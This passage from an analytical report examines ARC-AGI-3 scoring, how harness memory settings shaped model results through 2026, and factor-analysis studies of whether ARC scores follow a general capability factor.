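Mondorf and colleagues also looked for shared concepts in Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity. They recorded this activity after the model had processed a task's demonstrations, and checked whether it was more similar between tasks with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than between tasks with different ones. In the middle layers, it was more similar in 73% of comparisons (chance is 50%). The figure was still 72% when they compared only tasks that looked alike, so appearance doesn't explain the result. When they grouped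 tasks by ConceptARC's own concepts instead, it fell to 65%. The model seems to represent what happens to the objects across quite different puzzles, which is a form of abstraction, though not the one the benchmark's designers had in mind. They have not yet altered this activity to see whether the model's answers change, so it is unclear whether the model uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

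## March to November 2026: ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to about 100%

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was about 85%. At launch, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI. Eight months later, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%. But the two 100% figures measure different things, and the scores in between depend heavily on how much the test software let a model remember.

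### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 task is a small turn-based video game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

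Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that at launch, the prompt told AI models little more than that they were playing a game and should try to win. In the public game cd82, for example, the player has to work out that one key turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to reproduce the pattern in the top left corner.

In the earlier benchmarks, solvers got all their evidence from the demonstrations. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to decide what evidence to collect, and every experiment uses a move. Chollet and colleagues had written in January that the new format would require exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment. Memory later became the subject of a dispute.

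To prevent the overfitting it suspected on the earlier benchmarks, ARC Prize published only 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden, split evenly between a semi-private and a private set. It made the hidden games harder and gave them mostly different mechanics. Scores on the public and semi-private games therefore aren't comparable, and ARC Prize keeps public scores off its official leaderboard.

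### Turning moves into a score

The scoring compares the number of moves an AI system makes with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is h moves and the system completes the level in a moves, then

level score = (h/a)²

In an example from ARC Prize's documentation, the human baseline is ten moves. A system that takes ten moves scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as moves. In official tests, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, so a completed level can't score below about 4%.

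Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6 and total 21. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of the levels completed, so a player who finishes only level 1, the tutorial, gets at most 1/21, or 4.8%. The final score is the average of all the game scores.

Sources disagree about the human baseline because ARC Prize changed it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at launch, h was the second-best result among ten first-time players, and level scores were capped at 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the new rules to 14 April. The baseline is now the median among players who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle players if their number is even. Level scores are now capped at 115%.

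ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains the changes. In at least one game, players could miss the shortest route because of an early choice they had too little information to make, so a lucky player could set a baseline that others could not match through skill alone. Under the old cap, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%. ARC Prize says the new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, but GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. More lenient rules would not lower a score, so something else in GPT-5.4's result must have changed too.

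Under the new rules, a system can score 100% without matching the median player on every level. If it scores 115% on the first five levels of a six-level game, it can take about 26% more moves than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%.

As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% for people means that each game was completed by at least two people. According to ARC Prize's figures, players completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under ARC Prize's scoring. The average on the harder hidden games is presumably lower.

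The forum user momom2 complained that these rules guarantee high human scores and punish anything below human performance, making the metric nearly pass-or-fail. The arithmetic partly supports this. A model that took twice as many moves as a human would score only 7% if it completed the first three levels of every six-level game, and 25% if it finished every game. A steady improvement in play can therefore look like a sudden jump. But the models of early 2026 mostly failed to finish levels at all, so their low scores were not mainly due to slow play.

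### The scores and their harnesses

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes that a model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. All the scores in this table are for semi-private games.

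| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard, new prompt | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
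| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not stated | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100% |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's results list, which doesn't specify the harness. *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that results use one of the two harnesses. The list's GPT-6 score, 99.95%, matches the Provider Adapter run, so the list probably gives each model's best result. If so, the November scores show what models can do with their memory intact and aren't comparable with the July scores.

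Even the Standard scores don't all come from the same prompt. When Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5%, ARC Prize had just rewritten the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward (announcement, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). It didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, so the new prompt may explain some of the rise from 0.5% to 1.5%. The later rise to 62.7% is far too large for the prompt to explain.

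Forecasters had partly anticipated the speed of the rise. In June, a small prediction market, as shown on Mantic, put the chance that a model would reach a verified score of 50% before 2027 at about 52%. GPT-6 Astra did so in early September.

### How models failed in the spring

The low launch scores seemed to support the missing-ingredient view. In March, Vahdati and colleagues wrote about an earlier preview of the benchmark and concluded that even systems good at static puzzles lacked the autonomous learning central to human intelligence. Simple purpose-built systems had done somewhat better. The winning entry in a summer 2025 contest on the preview scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small neural network to predict which moves would change the screen, which helped it waste fewer moves.

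In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, to see why they failed. The most common failure it described was that a model identified what a key did but never found how to use it. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target.

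Models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules from those games. Sometimes a model won a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 moves using the false theory that a click teleported its character, which was close enough to work on that level. On the second level, where the player has to match shapes and push them, Opus 4.7 kept the same theory and made no progress.

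ARC Prize reported that Opus 4.7 settled confidently on wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 often named the right idea but didn't commit to it. On ar25, GPT-5.5 identified that movements were mirrored, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize described this as a failure to compress observations into a theory. But the harness was making GPT-5.5 forget its own reasoning after every move, which would produce much the same behavior.

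### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) attributes the low score to how the Standard harness handled memory.

The Standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 screens fit. On some levels, the model would have lost its first observations before finishing.

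OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next. Compaction replaces an overlong conversation with a summary, so the model can continue without losing everything it learned early on. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

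OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% from the semi-private games, so the two scores can't be compared, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* does compare them. The settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 1.4 on the logistic scale. The same increase from its semi-private score of 7.8% would give about 25%, which is lower than Opus 5's score. This estimate is rough, since the settings may help more or less on harder games.

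The experiment tests one version of the missing-ingredient view, that models can't learn a new game by playing it. Letting them remember their reasoning nearly tripled the score, when it should have made little difference if that view were right. A large part of what ARC Prize had measured as an inability to learn was forgetting caused by the test software, since the product OpenAI sells does have this memory. Even with better memory, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester on the same games.

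### Which help is fair

At launch, ARC Prize had said that its official leaderboard would use no special harness, because a future AGI system shouldn't need outside help with a new task. Another reason was that a harness could help greatly on one game and not at all on another. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness in which the model could write Python code to search its own history of moves. They developed it on three public games, and it solved all three in about as many moves as people take. ARC Prize then tried it on public games that the researchers had not seen. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35.

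ARC Prize concluded that gains from such a harness don't carry over to unseen games, but the results show that they carried over to some and not to others. Although The Decoder described tr87 as a known environment and bp35 as an unfamiliar one, neither was among the three games used to build the harness (ls20, ft09 and vc33), so the 97.1% on tr87 was on an unseen game. The two games also differ in difficulty, since half of the human players completed tr87 and only one in seven completed bp35. The tr87 score shows that Opus 4.6 could play at least one of these games well in March, when its official score was 0.5%.

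More tools did not reliably help the models of that spring. In May, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, and gave it memory and the ability to run code. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists its score as 5.2% on the easier public games. Harnesses with the answers built in can score much higher. ARC Prize published one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

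The first milestone winner in the 2026 contest, which ARC Prize announced after the 30 June deadline, also relied on fairly general tools. Tufa Labs ran a 27-billion-parameter model that plays by writing and running Python. The team found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse, and credited its gains to better base models and to showing the model images as well as text.

After OpenAI published its experiment, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general-purpose settings if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates a parity issue, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly.

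This seems a sensible rule for the software, but it doesn't cover training. A company could train a model on thousands of similar games and then test it with ordinary settings. ARC Prize counts this as overfitting too, but it can't inspect a training set the way it can inspect a harness.

### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games.

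| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Effort hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter, but in the Standard harness, going from low to maximum effort raises it by 45 points. A likely explanation is that in the Standard harness Astra lost its understanding after each move and used the extra reasoning to rebuild it, while the Provider Adapter let it keep that understanding, so it needed less reasoning. This counts against the targeted test-time compute reading, which expects the compute budget to determine the score.

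TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. But even when set to "none", Astra has been through OpenAI's training and can write out its thinking in its replies, so it isn't a base language model. Writing out its thinking this way may also explain why "none" beat "low" in the Standard harness, which preserved visible replies but discarded private reasoning. ARC Prize gives no explanation of its own.

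TNW also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which had appeared in its own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

Memory and the change of model both mattered, but memory can't be the main reason for the rise since July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with retained reasoning and compaction, while the newer Astra scored 62.7% on the harder semi-private games without them. Memory accounts for most of the remaining rise from 62.7% to 100%.

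ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness because it treats all companies alike and a model can write down whatever it needs to remember. Knowing what to write down is a real skill, and this harness tests it. But the people who set the human baseline could remember their thoughts between moves, so the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with them. Since September, ARC Prize has said it will report both.

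TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness NVIDIA built. TNW doesn't say which games NVIDIA used or how much its developers knew about them, so it's unclear whether the result meets Chollet's rule. If the harness was general, this July model already had most of the ability that Astra showed in September.

### High on ARC-AGI-2, low on ARC-AGI-3

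Several models that solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles do very badly at the games. These scores come from ARC Prize's results list.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
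| DeepSeek, V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inception, Mercury 3 Preview | 19 October | 61.8% | 0.2% |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 and 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Threshold catch-up can explain this if scores rise more steeply with capability on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-2, but a single capability would produce both gaps only if the ARC-AGI-3 curve were about 30 times as steep. Chance could have brought Inkling's ARC-AGI-2 score closer to Sonnet's, in which case the ARC-AGI-3 curve wouldn't need to be as steep. Sonnet 5.5's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain this way, because Gemini scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 and a steeper curve can't change which model ranks higher.

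Comparisons within a single company fit the threshold account better. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, nine days after Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%. Anthropic made both, so they presumably had access to the same interface settings and much the same training material. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, which came six weeks apart, show a similar jump. In both pairs, the model that did better on ARC-AGI-2 scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3, as one would expect if the games become playable at a certain level of capability.

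Different harnesses could also produce some of the split, because a model tested without retained reasoning would be at a disadvantage, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The shift OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol would raise Inkling 2 Small to about 10% and DeepSeek's model to about 20%, still far below Sonnet 5.5. Astra gained much more from its memory settings, but it understood the games better to begin with, and remembering a wrong theory doesn't help, as Opus 4.7's game of ka59 showed.

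The remaining explanation is targeted training, but the evidence for it is thin. Any developer can generate static puzzles for training, but hand-made games are much harder to produce. ARC Prize had to set up its own game studio and test 414 candidate games on people to end up with 135. If every developer trained its models for ARC-AGI-2 but only the richest trained theirs on games, a split in results would follow. Claude Opus 5's results offer some support for this, because it did far better than Claude Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3 but only tied with it on Witness, the private set of interactive puzzles.

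ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones, so a model trained on imitations of the public games would still have to learn new mechanics to reach 100%. But a developer that trained on a wide enough range of invented games might produce a model that can learn almost any small game. It would be hard to say whether such a model had overfitted or had acquired the ability ARC Prize wanted to measure. Giving the same models interactive tasks in a quite different format, with their memory settings on, would help to decide.

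Updates to the lagging models will also provide evidence. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash rose from 3.3% in September to 5.8% in October, while its ARC-AGI-2 score rose by five points. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar profile in July, with 92.5% on the puzzles and 7.8% on the games, and OpenAI's next major model scored 62.7% in the same harness two months later. If DeepSeek's and Thinking Machines' models improve in the same way without special training on games, that will favour the threshold account.

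### The prediction about efficiency

At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation before launch that an AI system able to complete the games would still need many more moves than people. Had that expectation held, it would have confirmed Chollet's view that machines can match human skill but not human efficiency at acquiring it.

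ARC Prize now says that a frontier model generally either fails to understand a game and makes no progress, or understands it and plays about as efficiently as a person. This matters for the complaint about the scoring, because if few models finish levels slowly, squaring the ratio has little effect on their scores and can't be the main cause of the steep rise.

Astra's notes suggest that it did this by recording the objects, their positions and the rules in its own compact shorthand and planning several moves ahead. In the spring, models had noticed what individual keys did but hadn't worked out how the game as a whole worked. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a different harness that let it run code, and there it wrote programs for each game. For the maze game tu93, it wrote separate solvers for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another program that compared its predictions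 with what happened. Chollet had argued in 2024 that language models would need a search over explicit programs to handle new tasks. Astra built something like this for itself when it had the tools, which suggests that training can produce an ability he expected engineers to add.

The comparison with people is limited because the score counts only moves, and a model can reason for as long as its budget allows before making one. ARC Prize paid people for completing games within a 90-minute session, with no bonus for using few moves, so they had good reason to try a key just to see what happened. By ARC Prize's measure, Astra learns more efficiently than the typical successful player, but it was much more expensive. The run in which it beat the human baseline cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

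### What comes after ARC-AGI-3

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported at ARC-AGI-3's launch that Chollet thought any rapid improvement on the test would be real progress towards AGI. In September, ARC Prize similarly called Astra a step change in what frontier models can do and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Knoop said the evidence that it is AGI was lacking.

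ARC Prize had already said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It held that an AGI system must be able to pass the benchmark, but that many systems short of AGI might pass it too. It also named specific limits, including the games' narrow scope and fixed format. The games are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and each has a definite goal that the player can reach. Most real problems are messier and often have no agreed end point.

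The persisting-gap reading depends largely on whether ARC Prize can find another task that people pass and AI fails. According to TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises a technology talk show, the foundation had started work on ARC-AGI-4 by March and had plans for ARC-AGI-5. It hoped to release one benchmark a year for the next two years if AI progress justified it, but had not committed to a timetable. In September, it said it was considering how to test recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves) and open-ended innovation.

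An untrained person can solve the earlier benchmarks' coloured-grid puzzles or small games in a few minutes, but few people could show open-ended innovation in a 90-minute session. If ARC-AGI-4 tests abilities like these, ARC Prize may have to give up the principle that its tasks are easy for ordinary people, and a low AI score would then be weaker evidence of a gap between AI and people in general. On 20 November, ARC Prize's results list still covered only the first three benchmarks, and the best models had scored above 95% on all of them.

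## Whether ARC scores follow a general factor: statistical studies, 2023 to 2026

On the general-factor view, models' ARC scores should lie near one curve when plotted against their general capability. To test this, researchers need a way to measure that capability, and they have taken their methods from psychology, where the debate over whether there is a single general intelligence goes back to 1904.

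### How factor analysis works

These studies start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, a single number per model can summarize much of the table. Factor analysis and the closely related principal component analysis are ways to find that number. In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. Each later component captures as much as possible of the variation that remains.

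In the simplest case, every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r. The first component's share of the variance is then

(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

If every pair among ten benchmarks has a correlation of 0.73, the first principal component explains 76% of the variance in scores. If the benchmarks are unrelated, it still explains 10% with ten benchmarks and 25% with four, and chance raises these figures when the sample of models is small. Percentages from studies with different numbers of benchmarks or models therefore aren't directly comparable.

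*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in tests on people. Psychologists agree on this pattern but not on its cause. Some think a single mental capacity produces it, while others think each test draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use.

### One factor or several

Early studies of language models disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues summarised models' scores with a few components. Ilić and Gignac, also in 2024, found one dominant factor, which explained about 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They called it achievement rather than intelligence. According to Krakauer, they thought it resembled crystallised intelligence and found little evidence of fluid intelligence. If they were right,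 a model could rank high on this factor and still fail at ARC, as the models of that time did.

Haznitrama and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2026 with 156 models and ten standard benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated strongly with it. In a separate analysis of ARC-AGI-2, the best predictor among their own tests was Raven's matrices in image form (a correlation of 0.87). Scores on the Raven's test had almost no correlation with the models' average on standard benchmarks (0.09), which suggests that ARC-AGI-2 measures something the general factor leaves out. But the 0.87 comes from only six models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99.

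Epoch AI found a weaker general factor in late 2025, when it analysed a more varied set of benchmarks that included computer use, video and games. The first component captured about half of the variance, and the second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced maths. Claude models scored highest, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". ARC-AGI is not among the most heavily weighted benchmarks in either component, so this analysis provides little direct evidence about ARC. Epoch also filled in many missing scores using the most similar models, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they are.

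Release dates also complicate the correlations, because any two benchmarks will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025, whatever they measure. Epoch AI warns that this raises the correlation between benchmarks that span many years. It found a median correlation of 0.73, with only a modest difference between benchmarks of the same type (0.79) and of different types (0.68). The small difference fits a general factor, but some of the correlation comes from release dates.

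Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. He used 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, science and programming. The first component explained 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share fell to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive, so improvement over time does not fully explain the general factor.

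He also claims that the factor has weakened. It explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among models from the next six months. He attributes the fall to companies specialising. But each period had only seven models, and the models may just have become more alike. For example, if models' general ability has a spread (standard deviation) of 15 points, and each of five benchmarks adds unrelated variation with a spread of 5 points, the first component explains 92% of the variance. If the spread in general ability shrinks to 8 points and the unrelated variation stays the same, the first component explains 78%, even though no model has become more specialised. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for models to differ.

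Krakauer also reports 64% on four benchmarks for the period after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but he used only four models, too few for the figure to be meaningful. In his permutation test, randomly shuffling the scores of seven models on four benchmarks produces a figure of at least 64% about one time in 20, and chance has a larger effect with four models. No second factor passes his test in any period. None of his data come from ARC-AGI, since the benchmark he calls ARC is evidently the AI2 science quiz.

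### Deep and contingent factors

In Epoch AI's analysis, Greg Burnham distinguishes two possible explanations for a strong general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and a developer has to improve each one separately, but developers pay for all of that work at once because customers want models that can do everything.

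The same table of scores could come from one general ability or from unrelated skills that all improve with spending. Suppose five developers with different budgets each divide their money evenly among ten unrelated skills. The developer with the biggest budget comes first at all ten, the next comes second at all ten, and every pair of benchmarks has a perfect rank correlation. A factor analysis finds one factor, although no skill helps any other. Krakauer's correction for release date doesn't solve this problem, because developers have different budgets at any given date, and each of them sells small and large models.

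To tell the worlds apart, someone has to change one thing and see what else changes. If a developer trained a model only on maths and programming and its ARC score rose, that would be evidence for the deep world. The nearest case is the released version of o3, which did well without direct training on ARC, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what else its training included.

Burnham treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced maths. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though he adds that this training might still carry over well to other tasks. He proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the general factor.

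ARC-AGI-2 came close to being that benchmark in March 2025, but every model scored near zero, so there was almost nothing to correlate. By the time scores had spread out, developers were reporting ARC results for their new models, had 1,120 public tasks to practise on, and were improving ARC scores along with their other results. Burnham also notes that benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention, so famous unusual benchmarks may not be representative of unusual benchmarks in general.

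A close fit between ARC scores and general capability therefore can't show which world we are in. A poor fit would be more informative, because it would be evidence against both the deep world and threshold catch-up.

### ARC-AGI-1 and the capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single capability score. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, uses the logistic formula of Ho and colleagues to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. The fit is Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a range of plausible values. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and uses each model's best score on each benchmark across all effort settings.

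Epoch AI gives "ARC-AGI", evidently the first version, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model must gain about 13 points on Epoch's capability scale to raise its score from 20% to 80%. The same improvement takes about 35 points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that Epoch gives the same difficulty as ARC-AGI.

The table compares the curve's predictions for individual models with their semi-private scores. Ho and colleagues list capabilities on an older scale, which can be converted to the ECI scale by setting the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. This conversion puts o3 at 146.7, close to its ECI of 147.1.

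| Model | Approximate ECI | Score predicted by Epoch's curve | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 129.0 | 3% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 14% | 10.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 141.4 | 30% | 34.5% |
| o4-mini | 145.7 | 52% | 41.8% (medium effort) |
| o3 | 146.7 | 57% | 53.0% (medium effort) |
| Grok 4 | 146.7 | 57% | 66.7% |

All seven predictions are within about ten points of the real score. Base models and reasoning models lie near the same curve. The small model o4-mini was about nine points ahead of GPT-4.5 on the general scale, so the curve predicts most of its ARC lead, which had looked like evidence for a missing ingredient.

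This is good evidence for threshold catch-up on ARC-AGI-1. Training on chains of thought raised scores in maths and science as well as ARC, so its effect counts as general capability in the ECI. But a supporter of the missing-ingredient view can say that this training was the ingredient, and that models needed it for many things besides ARC. The curve can't settle that disagreement, though it is evidence against the idea that the models lacked something only ARC required.

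The fit is also partly circular, because ARC scores are among the inputs to the index. ARC supplies only two of the 59 benchmarks, but most models have taken only a fraction of them, and the minimum for inclusion is four, so ARC can make up a larger share of a model's results. Epoch AI also gives more weight to more informative benchmarks, and ARC's steep curve separates mid-range models well. A model with a surprisingly high ARC score therefore gets a higher ECI, which moves it closer to the curve. A clean test would refit the index without ARC.

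### Fitting ARC-AGI-2

The same formula can be fitted to ARC-AGI-2 using two models with very different ECI scores. On the ECI, o3 scores 147.1 and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5. Chollet and colleagues report an ARC-AGI-2 score of 3.0% for o3, and ARC Prize lists 89.2% for Claude Fable 5. In log-odds, these percentages are −3.48 and 2.11. The slope is therefore 5.59/15.4, or about 0.36 per ECI point, and the curve crosses 50% at an ECI score of about 156.7.

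This curve predicts 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which has an ECI of 167 and scored 95.0%. The difference is about three tasks out of 120 and may reflect a ceiling. Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%, and on ARC-AGI-1 ten models scored exactly 98.5%.

The prediction for GPT-5.2 is much worse. The curve predicts 26% from its ECI of 153.8, but its reported score is about 53%. It would need an ECI of 157 to fit the curve. Chance in o3's score can't explain the miss. With 120 tasks, o3's true rate could be as high as about 8%, but a curve through that point still predicts only 39% for GPT-5.2. The real miss may be larger, since GPT-5.2's ARC scores probably raised its ECI.

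Ho and colleagues give Grok 4 the same capability as o3, but Grok 4 scored 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2, five times as much as o3. A second curve, drawn through Grok 4 and Claude Fable 5 instead, has a slope of about 0.24 and crosses 50% at a capability of 153.6.

| Model | Approximate ECI | Curve through o3 and Fable 5 | Curve through Grok 4 and Fable 5 | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 0% | 2% | 0.0% |
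| o4-mini | 145.7 | 2% | 13% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4 | 146.7 | 3% | (fitted) | 16.0% |
| o3 | 147.1 | (fitted) | 17% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | 26% | 51% | about 53% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | (fitted) | (fitted) | 89.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 98% | 96% | 95.0% |

The second curve predicts the scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra almost exactly, and its slope is close to the 0.21 of ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, from April 2025, score far below the curve, by the equivalent of seven or eight ECI points, while four later models from three companies lie on it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also seems to fall short, since it scored only 4.9% although Ho and colleagues rank it near the state of the art of 2025.

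There are at least three explanations for the shortfall. The early models may have had less practice, because ARC Prize published its new public tasks only three weeks before OpenAI released o3. ARC Prize designed the new tasks around the weaknesses of reasoning models from around that time, which would put those models below any curve that fits later ones. And ARC Prize's scores for o3 and o4-mini come from runs at medium effort, while the ECI uses each model's best results. The first explanation favours the targeted reading, and the other two are compatible with threshold catch-up.

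Six or seven models are too few to decide between these explanations. The ECI values are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's value can change without a retest. The positions of GPT-4.5, o4-mini and Grok 4 here also come from an older edition of the index than the rest. Testing more models from the second half of 2025 at matched effort would help most, because their scores lie on the steep part of the curve.

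The delay between similar scores on the two benchmarks also fits threshold catch-up. ARC-AGI-2 is 8 to 11 ECI points harder than ARC-AGI-1, depending on the curve. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the older scale of Ho and colleagues, or about 13 ECI points. At that rate, ARC-AGI-2 scores should have lagged ARC-AGI-1 scores by roughly eight to ten months. OpenAI released o3, which scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, in April 2025, and GPT-5.2, which scored about 53% on ARC-AGI-2, eight months later.

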